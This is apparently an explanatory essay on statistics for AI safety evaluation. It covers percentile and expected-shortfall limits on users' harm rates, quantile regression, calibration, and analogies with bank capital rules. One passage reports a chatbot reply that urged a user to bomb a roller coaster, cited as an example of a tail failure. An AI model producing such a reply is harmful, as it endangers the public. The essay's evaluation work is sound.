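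Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, developed a more general method. It starts with a sample of n losses, which are numerical scores for how bad each outcome was, sorted from smallest to largest as X₁ to Xₙ. The true share of the population at or below each Xᵢ is unknown, but its likely range depends only on i and n, whatever the population looks like (at least when ties are impossible). This makes it possible to calculate numbers b₁ to bₙ such that, with a chosen confidence,

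F(Xᵢ) ≥ bᵢ for every i

The upper bound on the 99th percentile is then the first Xᵢ whose bᵢ is at least 0.99. The same calculation bounds every other percentile at once.

*Prompt Risk Control* applies this method to the choice of a chatbot's system prompt. In one experiment, the researchers tested 20 candidate prompts on 3,500 user queries. They wanted 95% confidence that the 92.5th percentile of toxicity, scored from 0 to 1, was no more than 0.05. On new queries, the prompt with the highest helpfulness score exceeded this limit, while the most helpful prompt that had met the requirement stayed within it. With the first prompt, the reply at the 92.5th percentile told a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. With the second, the model refused the same request.

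The two sets of instructions were almost identical friendly descriptions of a helpful chatbot, so choosing by average helpfulness can miss a large difference in the tail of toxicity. But the experiment compared helpfulness with toxicity, not mean toxicity with a high percentile of it, so it doesn't show that a limit on mean toxicity would have missed the problem. It also took the percentile over replies to separate queries, so to apply the method to users, a developer would have to sample users and treat each one's harm rate as a loss.

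The guarantee requires a random sample from the population that the model will face after release. In a second experiment, the researchers used scored replies to ordinary queries to estimate median toxicity on deliberately hostile ones. The uncorrected upper bound was 0.00078, below the true median of 0.00083. Correcting for the difference between the two sets of queries raised the bound to 0.01541, which was above the true median but almost nineteen times as large. If the limit had been set slightly above the true median, using the corrected bound would have meant rejecting a chatbot that met the limit.

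Bounds can be too cautious even without such a shift. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) develops tighter ones. Its method uses n past losses to divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals. If past and future losses are independent draws from the same population, every way of distributing the future losses among these intervals is equally likely. The method treats each future loss as the highest value in its interval, calculates the risk for each arrangement, and sets the bound high enough to cover the chosen share of them.

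On an image-labelling task, the team aimed to keep the average loss between the 85th and 95th percentiles below 0.4 with 90% confidence. With the older bounds, the actual loss differed from this limit by about 0.31 on average. The new method cut this gap by 78.64%, to about 0.07, while staying within the limit in 90.4% of trials. A rival method from 2025 was also supposed to give tighter bounds, but in tests on the average loss of the worst 20% it succeeded in only about 84% of trials instead of the intended 90%. All the tests used image or text classifiers, not chatbots. Tighter bounds would mean rejecting fewer models that meet a deployment limit.

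### When few people are affected

Defenders of the mean can reply that a group's percentile may be high even when very few people are affected. Imagine a service with a million users, each having 100 conversations a month. A new model halves the mean harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, which prevents 50,000 harmful conversations a month. But in one group of 2,000 users, 30 people see their rates rise from 0.5% to 2%. They are 1.5% of the group, so its 99th percentile is now 2%, and a limit of 1% would block the release. Blocking it would spare those 30 people a total of 45 harmful conversations a month, but there would be 50,000 more across the whole service than if the model were released.

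This is a strong objection to letting every small group veto a release. Compounding is unlikely to make up such a difference, since each of the 30 people has only one or two extra harmful conversations a month. The objection weakens when the group is large or when its worst-off users have harmful conversations every week. It also depends on the developer having to give everyone the same model. If only one group fails, the developer could release the new model to everyone else and keep the old one for that group, provided it can recognise the group's members when they use the service.

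## How quantile regression estimates the percentile

A developer can find the 99th percentile of harm rates in one large group by sorting its users by rate and reading off the value 99% of the way up. Sorting is less useful when a group has only a few dozen members, or when a feature such as length of use takes so many values that few users share one. Children's growth charts pose the same problem. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) describes a chart that Koenker and three colleagues based on the heights of 2,305 Finnish children, each measured about 20 times between birth and age 20. They used quantile regression to draw a smooth curve for each percentile across all ages.

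Bassett and Koenker made such curves possible by replacing sorting with minimisation. The quantile of a list of numbers is the value that minimises a certain loss, and the same loss works when the quantile depends on features.

### The pinball loss

The mean of a list of numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance from them. A quantile minimises a lopsided distance instead, known as the pinball loss. If a user's harm rate is y and the guess is q, the loss at level τ is

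τ(y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.99, the penalty for guessing a user's harm rate one percentage point too low is 0.99, and the penalty for guessing one point too high is 0.01. The best guess is therefore one that few users' harm rates exceed.

Take ten users, eight with a harm rate of zero, one with 2% and one with 10%, and let τ = 0.85. Eight of the ten have a rate of zero and nine have a rate of 2% or less, so the 0.85 quantile is 2%. The pinball loss gives the same answer:

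| Guess | Loss from users below the guess | Loss from users above the guess | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.85 × (2 + 10) = 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 1.2% (the mean) | 0.15 × (8 × 1.2) = 1.44 | 0.85 × (0.8 + 8.8) = 8.16 | 9.6 |
| 2% | 0.15 × (8 × 2) = 2.4 | 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 × (8 × 10 + 8) = 13.2 | 0 | 13.2 |

Raising the guess by one percentage point adds 1 − τ to the loss for each user below it and subtracts τ for each user above it. Between 0% and 2%, eight users are below the guess and two are above, so each extra point adds 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 and subtracts 2 × 0.85 = 1.7. Between 2% and 10%, nine users are below and one is above, so each extra point adds 1.35 and subtracts only 0.85. The loss therefore falls until the guess reaches 2% and rises after that, so it is lowest at 2%.

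The same reasoning works for any population. If F(q) is the share of users with a rate of q or less, the average loss changes with q at the rate

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

As q increases, the loss falls while F(q) is below τ and rises once F(q) is above it. The loss is therefore lowest where F(q) reaches τ, which is the definition of the quantile. For the ten users at τ = 0.8, every guess from 0% to 2% gives the same minimum loss, and the quantile is the lowest of these guesses, 0%.

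Where the minimum lies depends only on how many users' rates fall above and below the guess, so the 0.85 quantile would stay at 2% even if the worst-served user's rate rose from 10% to 50%.

### Adding prompt categories and user contexts

To make the percentile depend on features, the developer needs one record for each user in each prompt category, giving the share of that user's conversations in the category that contained a harmful output. A simple model has two categories, weapons and self-harm, and two user contexts, adults and teenagers. Let S be 1 for self-harm and 0 for weapons, and let T be 1 for teenagers and 0 for adults. The model for the 99th percentile is then

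Q(0.99 | S, T) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂T + β₃ST

The last term is an interaction, which lets the gap between teenagers and adults differ between categories. Suppose that the fitted coefficients, in percentage points, are β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 0.4, β₂ = 0.3 and β₃ = 1.3. The fitted 99th percentiles are:

| | Weapons | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.5% | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9% |
| Teenagers | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8% | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 1.3 = 2.5% |

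β₂ means that in conversations about weapons, the 99th percentile is 0.3 points higher for teenagers than for adults. The interaction means that this gap is 1.3 points wider in conversations about self-harm, for a total of 1.6 points. With a limit of 1%, only teenagers' conversations about self-harm would fail.

These coefficients compare groups, not individuals. An adult at the 99th percentile would not necessarily have a rate 0.3 points higher as a teenager. That would follow only if people kept the same rank in both groups, an assumption Koenker calls rank invariance.

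The fitted coefficients are those with the smallest total pinball loss over all records. Because the loss consists of straight lines, a computer can find them by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear cost under linear constraints. For each record i, write the gap between the actual rate yᵢ and the fitted percentile as uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ is the amount above the fit and vᵢ the amount below. The problem is then to

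minimise Σ [τuᵢ + (1 − τ)vᵢ]

subject to yᵢ = (fitted percentile for record i) + uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0

The simplex algorithm finds the quantile regression fit by moving between candidate fits that each pass exactly through as many records as there are coefficients, lowering the loss as it goes. Interior-point algorithms are usually faster on large datasets. Koenker distributes free software for both.

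If there are no ties, the best fit leaves almost exactly the intended share of records above it. With 10,000 records and 29 coefficients, a fit at the 99th percentile passes through 29 records and leaves between 71 and 100 above it. This holds only for the records as a whole, so a badly chosen model can still leave far too many records above the fit in one cell (a combination of category and context) and too few in another.

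The four-coefficient model above has one coefficient per cell, so fitting it gives the same answer as sorting each cell separately. Regression starts to help when there are fewer coefficients than cells. With 20 categories and 10 contexts there are 200 cells, but a model without interactions has only 1 + 19 + 9 = 29 coefficients. Such a model assumes that the gap between teenagers and adults is the same in every category. In the invented example, a model without the interaction could not match all four cells and might well miss the one that breaks the limit. A developer could start with the 29-coefficient model and add interactions where there is reason to expect them.

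A straight-line model can also predict impossible rates, such as −0.2%. One solution is to fit the model to a transformed rate, such as its logarithm, and convert the result back. This works because a transformation that keeps values in the same order also keeps their percentiles, so the 99th percentile of the logarithm of a rate is the logarithm of its 99th percentile. The same isn't generally true of means. However, zero has no logarithm, and most users may have a rate of zero.

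### Yes-or-no outputs, zeros and crossing curves

The regression is run on users' harm rates rather than on individual outputs. If each output were scored 1 if harmful and 0 if not, the 99th percentile of the scores would be 0 whenever at most 1% of outputs were harmful, and 1 otherwise. Even GPT-5.4's rate for sexual content, about 0.11%, would give 0. In 1975 the economist Charles Manski proposed a method for yes-or-no data that assumes a hidden continuous score behind each outcome. It can estimate how features shift that score, but Koenker notes that it does so only up to an unknown scale, so the result could not be compared with a limit on harm rates.

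Averaging each user's outputs into a rate reduces the problem without removing it. Suppose that every user has ten conversations, each with a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 99.005% of users will then have no harmful conversation, and the 99th percentile of observed rates is zero. With eleven conversations each, the share falls to 98.906%, and the 99th percentile jumps to one in eleven, or 9.1%, although the model is no more dangerous. (Part of the difficulty is that observed rates are noisy estimates of underlying ones.)

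Ties at zero also upset the regression itself. Several sets of coefficients may fit equally well, and the usual formulas for uncertainty no longer apply, because they assume that rates vary smoothly around the percentile. There are three standard repairs:

- Jittering works on counts of harmful conversations. The analyst adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each user's count, fits the regression to the smoothed values, and rounds the fitted percentile down to a whole count. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and averaging the coefficients reduces the added noise.
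- A two-part model first estimates the share of users with no harmful conversations, p₀, and then fits a quantile regression to the rest. If p₀ is at least 0.99, the 99th percentile is zero. Otherwise it equals the quantile at level (0.99 − p₀)/(1 − p₀) among the affected users. If 97% of users have a rate of zero, this is the 67th percentile of the other 3%.
- Censored quantile regression, which the economist James Powell developed in the 1980s, treats zero as a floor under a hidden score that can go lower. The fitted percentile is the larger of zero and the usual linear formula. The loss can then have several local minima, so fitting takes more care.

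The two-part model seems the most natural choice here, because what makes a user have any harmful conversations may differ from what makes them have many. But none of the repairs adds information about the tail. If 3% of users have any harmful conversations, the 67th percentile among them depends on the same few people as the 99th percentile of all users.

Fitting several percentiles separately can also produce lines that cross. Suppose the fitted 95th percentile of the harm rate, in percent, is 0.2 + 0.10h and the fitted 99th is 1.0 + 0.02h, where h is a user's hours of use per week. The lines cross at ten hours. For someone who uses the model for 15 hours a week, the 95th percentile would be 1.7% and the 99th only 1.3%, which is impossible. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, but this matters only if they cross within the range of users' hours.

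The simplest way to fix crossing is to sort the fitted percentiles for each combination of features, so that the highest value becomes the highest percentile. The developer can also fit all the percentiles together under a constraint that prevents crossing. If the limit applies only to the 99th percentile, crossing doesn't directly affect the decision, but it is a sign that a straight line may be the wrong shape for the tail.

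### Why uncertainty grows in the tail

For n independent users, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(Q(τ))

where f(Q(τ)) is the density of users at the quantile, meaning how closely their rates are packed together there. If many users have rates close to the quantile, adding or dropping a few barely moves the estimate. In the tail, neighbouring users may be far apart.

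The formula's numerator shrinks towards the tail, from 0.5/√n at the median to about 0.1/√n at the 99th percentile, but the density in the denominator usually shrinks much faster, so the standard error grows. If the share of users with a rate above r falls in proportion to 1/r², then with 3,000 users the standard error is 0.9% of the value at the median, 9% at the 99th percentile and 29% at the 99.9th.

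When the percentile depends on features, the formula uses the density for each combination of them. The developer has to estimate these densities, and the *User's Guide* for the statistical software EViews points to a large literature on how best to do so. One common method measures the distance between the quantiles just above and just below the chosen level. Only 1% of users are above the 99th percentile, so the estimate there is based on few users.

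### How many users each cell needs

A developer can avoid estimating densities by using the highest rate among a cell's sampled users as an upper bound on the 99th percentile. By the calculation given earlier, 95% confidence requires at least 299 independent users per cell, since with 298 the bound could fail 5.004% of the time. Covering 200 cells therefore takes 200 × 299 = 59,800 users, or fewer if some appear in several categories.

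This is enough if one failing cell blocks the whole release. A model with a bad cell has a less than 5% chance of passing that cell, however many other cells there are. A developer that wants to release the model to only some groups needs confidence in every cell's result at once. With 200 cells, the simple correction used earlier for 100 groups requires 826 users per cell, or 165,200 in all.

With samples of 299 users per cell, the developer would also reject many acceptable models. If 0.5% of a cell's users have rates above the limit, its 99th percentile is within the limit, but the chance that all 299 sampled users are within it is only 22%. A model with 200 such cells would almost never pass. With 473 users in a cell, the developer can allow one above the limit and keep 95% confidence, which raises the cell's chance of passing to about 32%. A release rule that acceptable models usually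 pass needs thousands of users per cell, or a regression that pools data across cells.

### Extremal quantile regression

Pooling again relies on the standard error, and so on the assumption that estimation errors follow a normal distribution. That assumption is poor when few users lie beyond the percentile. Chernozhukov's *Extremal quantile regression* works out the theory for such cases.

The distribution of the estimate's errors depends on the expected number of records beyond the quantile, (1 − τ)n. If this number grows without limit as the sample grows, the errors approach a normal distribution. If it stays small, they follow an extreme value distribution, the kind that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. This distribution is lopsided, so the estimate may be too high more often than too low, or the reverse, and a symmetrical margin of error is misleading.

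Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2009), in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models*, compared the two approximations on simulated samples of 200 observations from a distribution with very heavy tails. With 5 or 40 observations beyond the quantile, the extreme value approximation was much closer to the truth. With 60, the two were about equally good. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using extreme value methods when the number of observations beyond the quantile, divided by the number of coefficients, is below about 20 to 40.

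The overview *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) puts the threshold at about 30 users beyond the percentile for each coefficient, although 15 to 20 may be enough when the features are continuous. At the 99th percentile, a model with one coefficient for each of 200 equal cells would need 3,000 users per cell to reach 30, or 600,000 in all. The model with 29 coefficients would need about 87,000.

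That lower figure assumes features of roughly equal size. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that if a feature applies to only 2% of the sample, its coefficient behaves as though it were estimated from only that 2%. By the same logic, a user context that covers 0.5% of records still needs 600,000 records in total for 30 of its own to lie beyond the percentile. Pooling therefore helps least with small groups, and an overall percentile can miss a group of that size.

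Below the threshold, the ordinary bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, fails for extreme quantiles because no resample can contain a rate higher than the highest one observed. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend a modified form of subsampling, which draws many smaller samples and uses a less extreme percentile in each, so that the same number of users lie beyond it. For example, ten of 1,000 users lie beyond the 99th percentile, and ten users in a subsample of 81 lie beyond roughly the 88th. The method measures how far each subsample's 88th percentile is from the full sample's 88th percentile, then rescales these differences by the spacing between nearby quantiles to get a margin of error for the 99th.

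They tried this on 1,738 daily returns of Citigroup's shares from 2009 to 2015, modelling the worst days as a function of the previous day's returns for Citigroup and two market indices. The ordinary and extreme value intervals were similar in the middle of the distribution, but the ordinary ones were often narrower in the tail, especially within the worst 5% of days. Chernozhukov and colleagues conclude that the ordinary intervals substantially understate the uncertainty there. If a deployment decision relied on an interval that was too narrow, it could let through models whose true percentile is above the limit.

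If a sample has almost no records beyond the percentile, analysts can only estimate a less extreme percentile and extrapolate, assuming that the tail follows a particular mathematical form. For the worst 0.5% of days in the Citigroup data, the direct estimate of the effect of a fall in Citigroup's own shares the day before was −2.2, and the extrapolated estimate was −4.8. The data contain only about nine such days, which is too few for a model with seven coefficients to tell which estimate is closer to the true value.

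Harm rates may not meet two of the theory's assumptions. The outcome must be continuous, which rules out having a large share of users with a rate of exactly zero. Extreme events also must not cluster, but one jailbreak that spreads online could raise many users' rates together. The extremal method is therefore best suited to users with many conversations, whose rates can take many values.

### Correcting a fitted percentile with held-out users

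A fitted percentile can also be wrong because the model has the wrong functional form or overfits its training data. Conformal calibration corrects for this using m users held out of the fitting. For each of them, the developer subtracts the fitted percentile from the user's actual harm rate. The developer then sorts these gaps from smallest to largest and adds the gap ranked 0.99(m + 1), rounded up, to every fitted percentile. With 999 held-out users, this is the 990th gap.

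The correction works if the held-out users and a future user are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information. The future user's gap is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks. The user's rate therefore has at least a 99% chance of being at or below the corrected figure, even if the regression was poor. A poor regression makes the corrected figure less useful, for instance by setting it far too high for most groups.

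The method needs at least 99 held-out users, 200 fewer than the bound based on the highest rate, because its guarantee is weaker. The 99% is an average over all the held-out samples the developer might have drawn. For a single group with no regression, the corrected figure from 99 users is their highest rate, which exceeds the true 99th percentile in only 63% of samples.

The guarantee also holds only on average across groups, so it can fail for a small group, just as a limit on the overall percentile can. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for teenagers has to calibrate on teenagers alone. Calibrating separately for each of 200 cells would take at least 19,800 held-out users, in addition to those used for fitting.

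### Predicting when a prompt will first fail

The closest published uses of quantile regression on language models take quantiles over outputs or models instead of users. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many times a model must answer a prompt before it produces an unsafe output.

For each prompt, Davidov and colleagues estimated a low quantile of the number of attempts up to the first unsafe output, so that in 90% of cases this output would come no earlier than predicted. If the outputs are independent, the quantile follows from the chance that a single output is unsafe, called the prompt's elicitation probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the first unsafe output takes 1,000 attempts on average, but there is a 10% chance of seeing one within 106. They suggest using such predictions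 to flag risky prompts or set usage limits.

The main obstacle is censoring. If a prompt produces nothing unsafe in 500 attempts, the researchers know only that the first failure would come later, so it would be a mistake to treat the prompt as safe. The same problem arises in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive. Similarly, ten harmless conversations don't mean that a user's underlying harm rate is zero.

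To deal with this, Davidov and colleagues first fitted a model that predicts quantiles at many levels from the text of a prompt, and sorted the predictions so that they didn't cross. Then they used separate calibration prompts to estimate, for each level, how often an unsafe output arrived before the predicted number of attempts. They kept the highest level for which the estimate was no more than 10%. Their method adjusts the quantile level, whereas the method for user rates described above adds a fixed amount to every prediction.

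Calibration takes a lot of computation because safe prompts need many attempts to produce an unsafe output. Davidov and colleagues therefore decided at random, before any sampling, whether to test each calibration prompt. They sampled each chosen prompt until it produced an unsafe output or reached a preset number of attempts. A chosen prompt that had a one in four chance of selection counted four times, to stand in for similar prompts that they had skipped. They set the chances to keep these weights as small as possible on average within a fixed total budget of attempts. As a result, a prompt that needs four times as many attempts gets half the chance of selection (unless the chance reaches its maximum of 100%). They also capped the attempts per prompt so that no prompt could have a very large weight.

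Their main experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B received the first half of each sentence and wrote the rest, and an automatic classifier judged whether the result was toxic. The team used half of the prompts for fitting, with 500 responses to each (about 25 million in all), another 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.

The calibrated predictions came close to the 90% target at every budget tested and varied little over five runs. A larger budget mainly allowed higher, more informative predictions. A simpler way of spreading the budget missed the target when the budget was small. Without calibration, the predictions were too cautious. But in a test on 100,000 simulated prompts, the uncalibrated predictions fell short of the target, so a fitted quantile can be wrong in either direction.

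The formal guarantee is slightly looser than these results. If w is the largest weight that any prompt can have and m the number of calibration prompts, the coverage is at least

0.90 − √[(2w² + 5) × log(1/δ) / m]

with probability 1 − δ. In the main experiment w was 2 and m about 19,900, so the team could be 95% confident of at least 85.6% coverage. An allowance of 4.4 points is tolerable with a target of 90%, but with a target of 99% it would permit more than five times the intended share of failures. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of m, cutting the allowance to half a point would take about 1.6 million calibration prompts.

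Davidov and colleagues also warn that their guarantee holds on average over all prompts and may not hold for a chosen subgroup, such as the prompts with the lowest predictions. This is a serious restriction for a limit set within each category and user group. The study is useful mainly as evidence that calibration can make a rough quantile model usable when failures are rare and the budget is limited.

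### High percentiles across models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used quantile regression to estimate how well a language model can perform for a given amount of computing power. Their data covered about 5,000 models with existing benchmark results and 2,400 more that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the 98th percentile of scores as a function of the computing power used in a model's initial training. For models trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the fitted 98th percentile was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

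They replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which can rise with computing power but always stays between 0 and 100%. They also rounded off the corner of the pinball loss at zero to make fitting easier. Both changes would suit harm rates, though a developer would have no reason to assume that the rate always rises with a feature such as length of use.

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of curve by fitting each to one period's models and checking it on the next period's. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods. The error is the difference between 98% and the actual share of models at or below the curve.

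| Type of fit | Error in the same period (points) | Error in the next period (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One value for all models | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Separate value for each range of computing power | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| S-shaped curve | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| More flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Separate values did slightly better than the S-shaped curve in the period used for fitting but did worse in the next period. This supports pooling cells in a simple model, at least when the true relationship is smooth. But an error of 2.2 points is large when only 2% of models should lie above the curve. With the same error in a 99th percentile of harm rates, about 3% of users could exceed the limit instead of 1%.

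Errors also differed by subject. On four of the six benchmarks, the overall share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target from one period to the next. In mathematics, newer models exceeded the old curve more often than the target implied, because performance at a given level of computing power was still improving.

Testing thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also developed an algorithm that selects fewer models to test. It favours models whose results would most reduce uncertainty about the curve relative to the cost of testing them, and it spreads its choices over the whole range of computing power. With about 20% of the testing budget, and 5% on two benchmarks, it came close to the curve obtained by testing every model. A developer could similarly choose which users' conversations to grade, since it knows their context before grading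 any of them.

Zhang and colleagues argue for using the 98th percentile rather than the highest score at each level of computing power. The highest score tends to rise as researchers test more models, even if nothing else changes, while a percentile does not. Researchers can also check a percentile by counting how many new models exceed it. The highest score depends on a single result, which may be a fluke. One small model scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model built on the same base model scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but they mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked test questions as possible reasons for such isolated results.

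The first part of this argument applies equally to harm rates. A limit on the worst user's rate would become stricter each time the developer sampled more people, and a service with a hundred million users could hardly ever meet it. The part about flukes applies less well. An extreme harm rate may come from a grading error or a researcher attacking the model, and then it makes sense to give it little weight. But it may also come from someone in a crisis whom the model answers badly every day, and a 99th percentile gives that person's rate just as little weight.

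## The case for measuring the whole tail

In the earlier comparison of three invented models, model C passed a limit on the 99th percentile although 0.5% of its users had a harm rate of 18.01%. It would still pass if their rate rose to 90%.

Critics of percentiles therefore want to limit a figure that rises whenever the worst cases get worse. The usual candidate is expected shortfall, which here means the average harm rate among the 1% of users with the highest rates. Expected shortfall takes more data to estimate than a percentile does. The worst cases may also be too rare to appear in any test, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast failures they haven't yet seen.

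### Expected shortfall

The expected shortfall at level τ is the average of all the quantiles above τ:

ES(τ) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from τ to 1

At τ = 0.99, half of model C's worst-served 1% of users have a harm rate of 18.01% and the other half have a rate of 0.01%, so the average is 9.01%. Under model B, 2% of users have a rate of 4.51%, so everyone in the worst-served 1% has that rate and the average is 4.51%.

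| Model | Mean rate | 99th percentile | Expected shortfall at 99% | Expected shortfall at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.1% | 4.51% | 4.51% | 3.61% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.01% | 9.01% | 3.61% |

Of the three models, C has the lowest 99th percentile but the highest expected shortfall at 99%. Expected shortfall at 99% also ranks the models in the same order as total damage did when repeated harm to one person compounded.

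A common shorter definition, the average rate among users above the percentile, fails when many users share the same rate. It gives 18.01% for C and is undefined for B, because none of B's users has a rate above 4.51%.

A developer who has found a group's percentile by minimising the pinball loss can get the expected shortfall from the same calculation:

ES(τ) = mean rate + (smallest average pinball loss)/(1 − τ)

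In the earlier example of ten users, eight had a rate of zero, one had 2% and one had 10%. At τ = 0.85 the smallest total loss was 9.2, or 0.92 per user, and the mean was 1.2%. The expected shortfall is then 1.2 + 0.92/0.15, or 7.33%. Directly averaging the 15% of users with the highest rates gives the same answer, since that group is one and a half users: the user at 10%, and the user at 2% counted at half weight.

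Expected shortfall also works better than a percentile when harm comes in several categories. In the earlier case where two separate groups, each 0.6% of users, had high rates of different harms, the 99th percentile was zero in both categories. If those high rates are 10%, the expected shortfall is 6% in each category and 10% for the two combined. The combined figure can't exceed the sum of the separate ones, because the 1% of users with the highest combined rates can't have a higher average in any one category than the 1% with the highest rates in that category. A developer that limits expected shortfall in each category therefore also limits it for the total.

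Expected shortfall, though, is still an average over the tail. At the 97.5% level, it is 3.61% for both B and C, although C concentrates about the same amount of harm in a quarter as many users. For each model, the worst-served 2.5% include all the high-rate users, so the figure depends only on that group's total number of harmful conversations. Depending on the level chosen, expected shortfall can therefore hide the same kind of concentration as the mean.

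### The change in bank regulation

Bank regulators relied on a percentile for years before replacing it. A bank's 99% value at risk is the 99th percentile of its possible losses over a given period, so the bank should have only a 1% chance of losing more than that. Under 1996 rules from the Basel Committee, a forum in which national banking supervisors agree on common standards, banks could use this figure, calculated over ten days, to work out how much capital to hold against trading losses.

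That capital proved insufficient during the financial crisis. In *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the Basel Committee concluded that value at risk could not capture tail risk and that its use had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk". It proposed using a 97.5% expected shortfall instead, which it expected to capture about as much risk as the 99% value at risk while giving more stable results.

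The 97.5% expected shortfall and the 99% value at risk are nearly equal if losses follow a normal distribution, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If large losses are more common, so that the chance of a loss greater than r falls in proportion to 1/r², the expected shortfall is 26% higher. The new rule therefore requires more capital when the tail is heavy and about the same amount otherwise.

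The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change in January 2016 and kept it in a revised standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). Banks must also calculate the figure under the market conditions of the 12 months that would have been worst for their current holdings, looking back to at least 2007. A developer could likewise calculate users' harm rates from the worst month of past traffic instead of an average one.

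### How a percentile limit changes behaviour

The Committee's concern about incentives has support in economic theory. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how a rational investor would respond to a limit on value at risk. Their investor may finish below a set level of wealth, the floor, with a probability of at most α:

P(final wealth ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α

For moderately bad markets, the investor's best strategy is to buy just enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. For the very worst markets, which have a total probability of α, the investor buys none, because protection costs most there and the rule doesn't require it. Paying for protection against moderate losses leaves less money for everything else, so when a large loss comes, it is larger than it would have been with no limit.

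Basak and Shapiro then replaced the value-at-risk rule with a limit on the expected loss. Under that limit, the investor lost less in bad markets than with no limit. For reasonable parameter values, expected losses under the value-at-risk rule could be several times those under the expected-loss limit.

These results come from a model of investment and depend on its details. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that value-at-risk limits tended to make markets less volatile but in some cases raised the probability of extreme losses. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allowed prices to jump and found that the investor then bought more protection, which reduced the problem.

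A developer with limited time for safety work could face a similar incentive. Suppose a model gives 0.8% of its users a harm rate of 20%, another 1.2% a rate of 2%, and everyone else a rate near zero. The 99th percentile of users' harm rates is then 2%, which exceeds a limit of 1%. The developer can either cut the 2% rate to 0.9% or cut the 20% rate to 10%. For every 100,000 users with 100 conversations each, the first repair prevents 1,320 harmful conversations and the second prevents 8,000, but only the first gets the model under the limit. The first repair lowers expected shortfall from 16.4% to 16.2%, while the second lowers it to 8.4%.

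The analogy with investors is imperfect because they save money by leaving the worst outcomes unprotected, whereas a developer has other reasons to prevent its worst failures, including lawsuits and its reputation. The incentive to neglect those failures would be strongest if the developer tuned its model automatically until it passed.

### Estimating and checking expected shortfall

Defenders of the percentile reply that expected shortfall is harder to measure. Percentiles' standard errors already grow in the tail, and expected shortfall also depends on how extreme the few highest rates are. If a developer sampled 3,000 of model C's users and knew each one's underlying rate exactly, it would expect about 15 high-rate users, give or take four. The estimated shortfall would be 9.01% with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

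Very small groups of users can also change the expected shortfall. If one user in 10,000 had a harm rate of 100%, the expected shortfall at 99% would rise by about one percentage point. To be 95% confident that such users are rarer than one in 10,000, the developer would need to sample about 30,000 people without finding any. To be equally confident that the 99th percentile is within the limit, the developer would need to sample only 299 people, provided that none of them exceeds it.

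Group limits are also less useful with expected shortfall. If every group's 99th percentile is within a limit, so is the 99th percentile of all users combined, but this isn't true of expected shortfall. Suppose two groups are the same size. In one, every user has a harm rate of 9%. In the other, 0.1% of users have a rate of 90% and the rest have a rate of zero. Each group has an expected shortfall of 9%. When the groups are combined, the worst-served 1% consist of the users at 90%, who are 0.05% of the total, and others at 9%, so the expected shortfall is 13.05%.

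The same example shows why expected shortfall has no equivalent of the pinball loss, which is minimized at the correct percentile for any population. If such a loss existed, 9% would minimize it for each group separately and therefore for the two combined, but the correct figure for the two combined is 13.05%. Statisticians can avoid this problem by fitting the percentile and the expected shortfall jointly, but this requires a more complicated model.

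After release, a forecast of expected shortfall is harder to check than a forecast of a percentile. To check a 99th percentile, the developer counts how many users exceed it. Out of 10,000 independent users, about 100 should, and 150 would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. To check an expected shortfall, the developer must also compare those users' harm rates with the forecast, and a few extreme users can decide the result.

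Bank regulators kept the percentile for this purpose. Although capital depends on expected shortfall, the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* requires banks to backtest their overall models against a 99% value at risk, which means comparing the models' forecasts with later results. A developer could likewise set a release limit on expected shortfall and check the percentile later.

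Extreme percentiles can also be impossible to check. The Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to measure the risk that borrowers default using a one-year value at risk at the 99.9% level. The Committee accepts that standard backtesting can't properly validate a model at that level and tells banks to rely more on stress tests and hypothetical scenarios.

### Forecasting beyond the test set

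A random sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of containing the worst prompt out of 100,000. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast how dangerous that worst prompt will be. They start by estimating each test prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single reply to that prompt is harmful. Even if all the replies in a test are harmless, these probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the researchers have a trend to extrapolate.

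They convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

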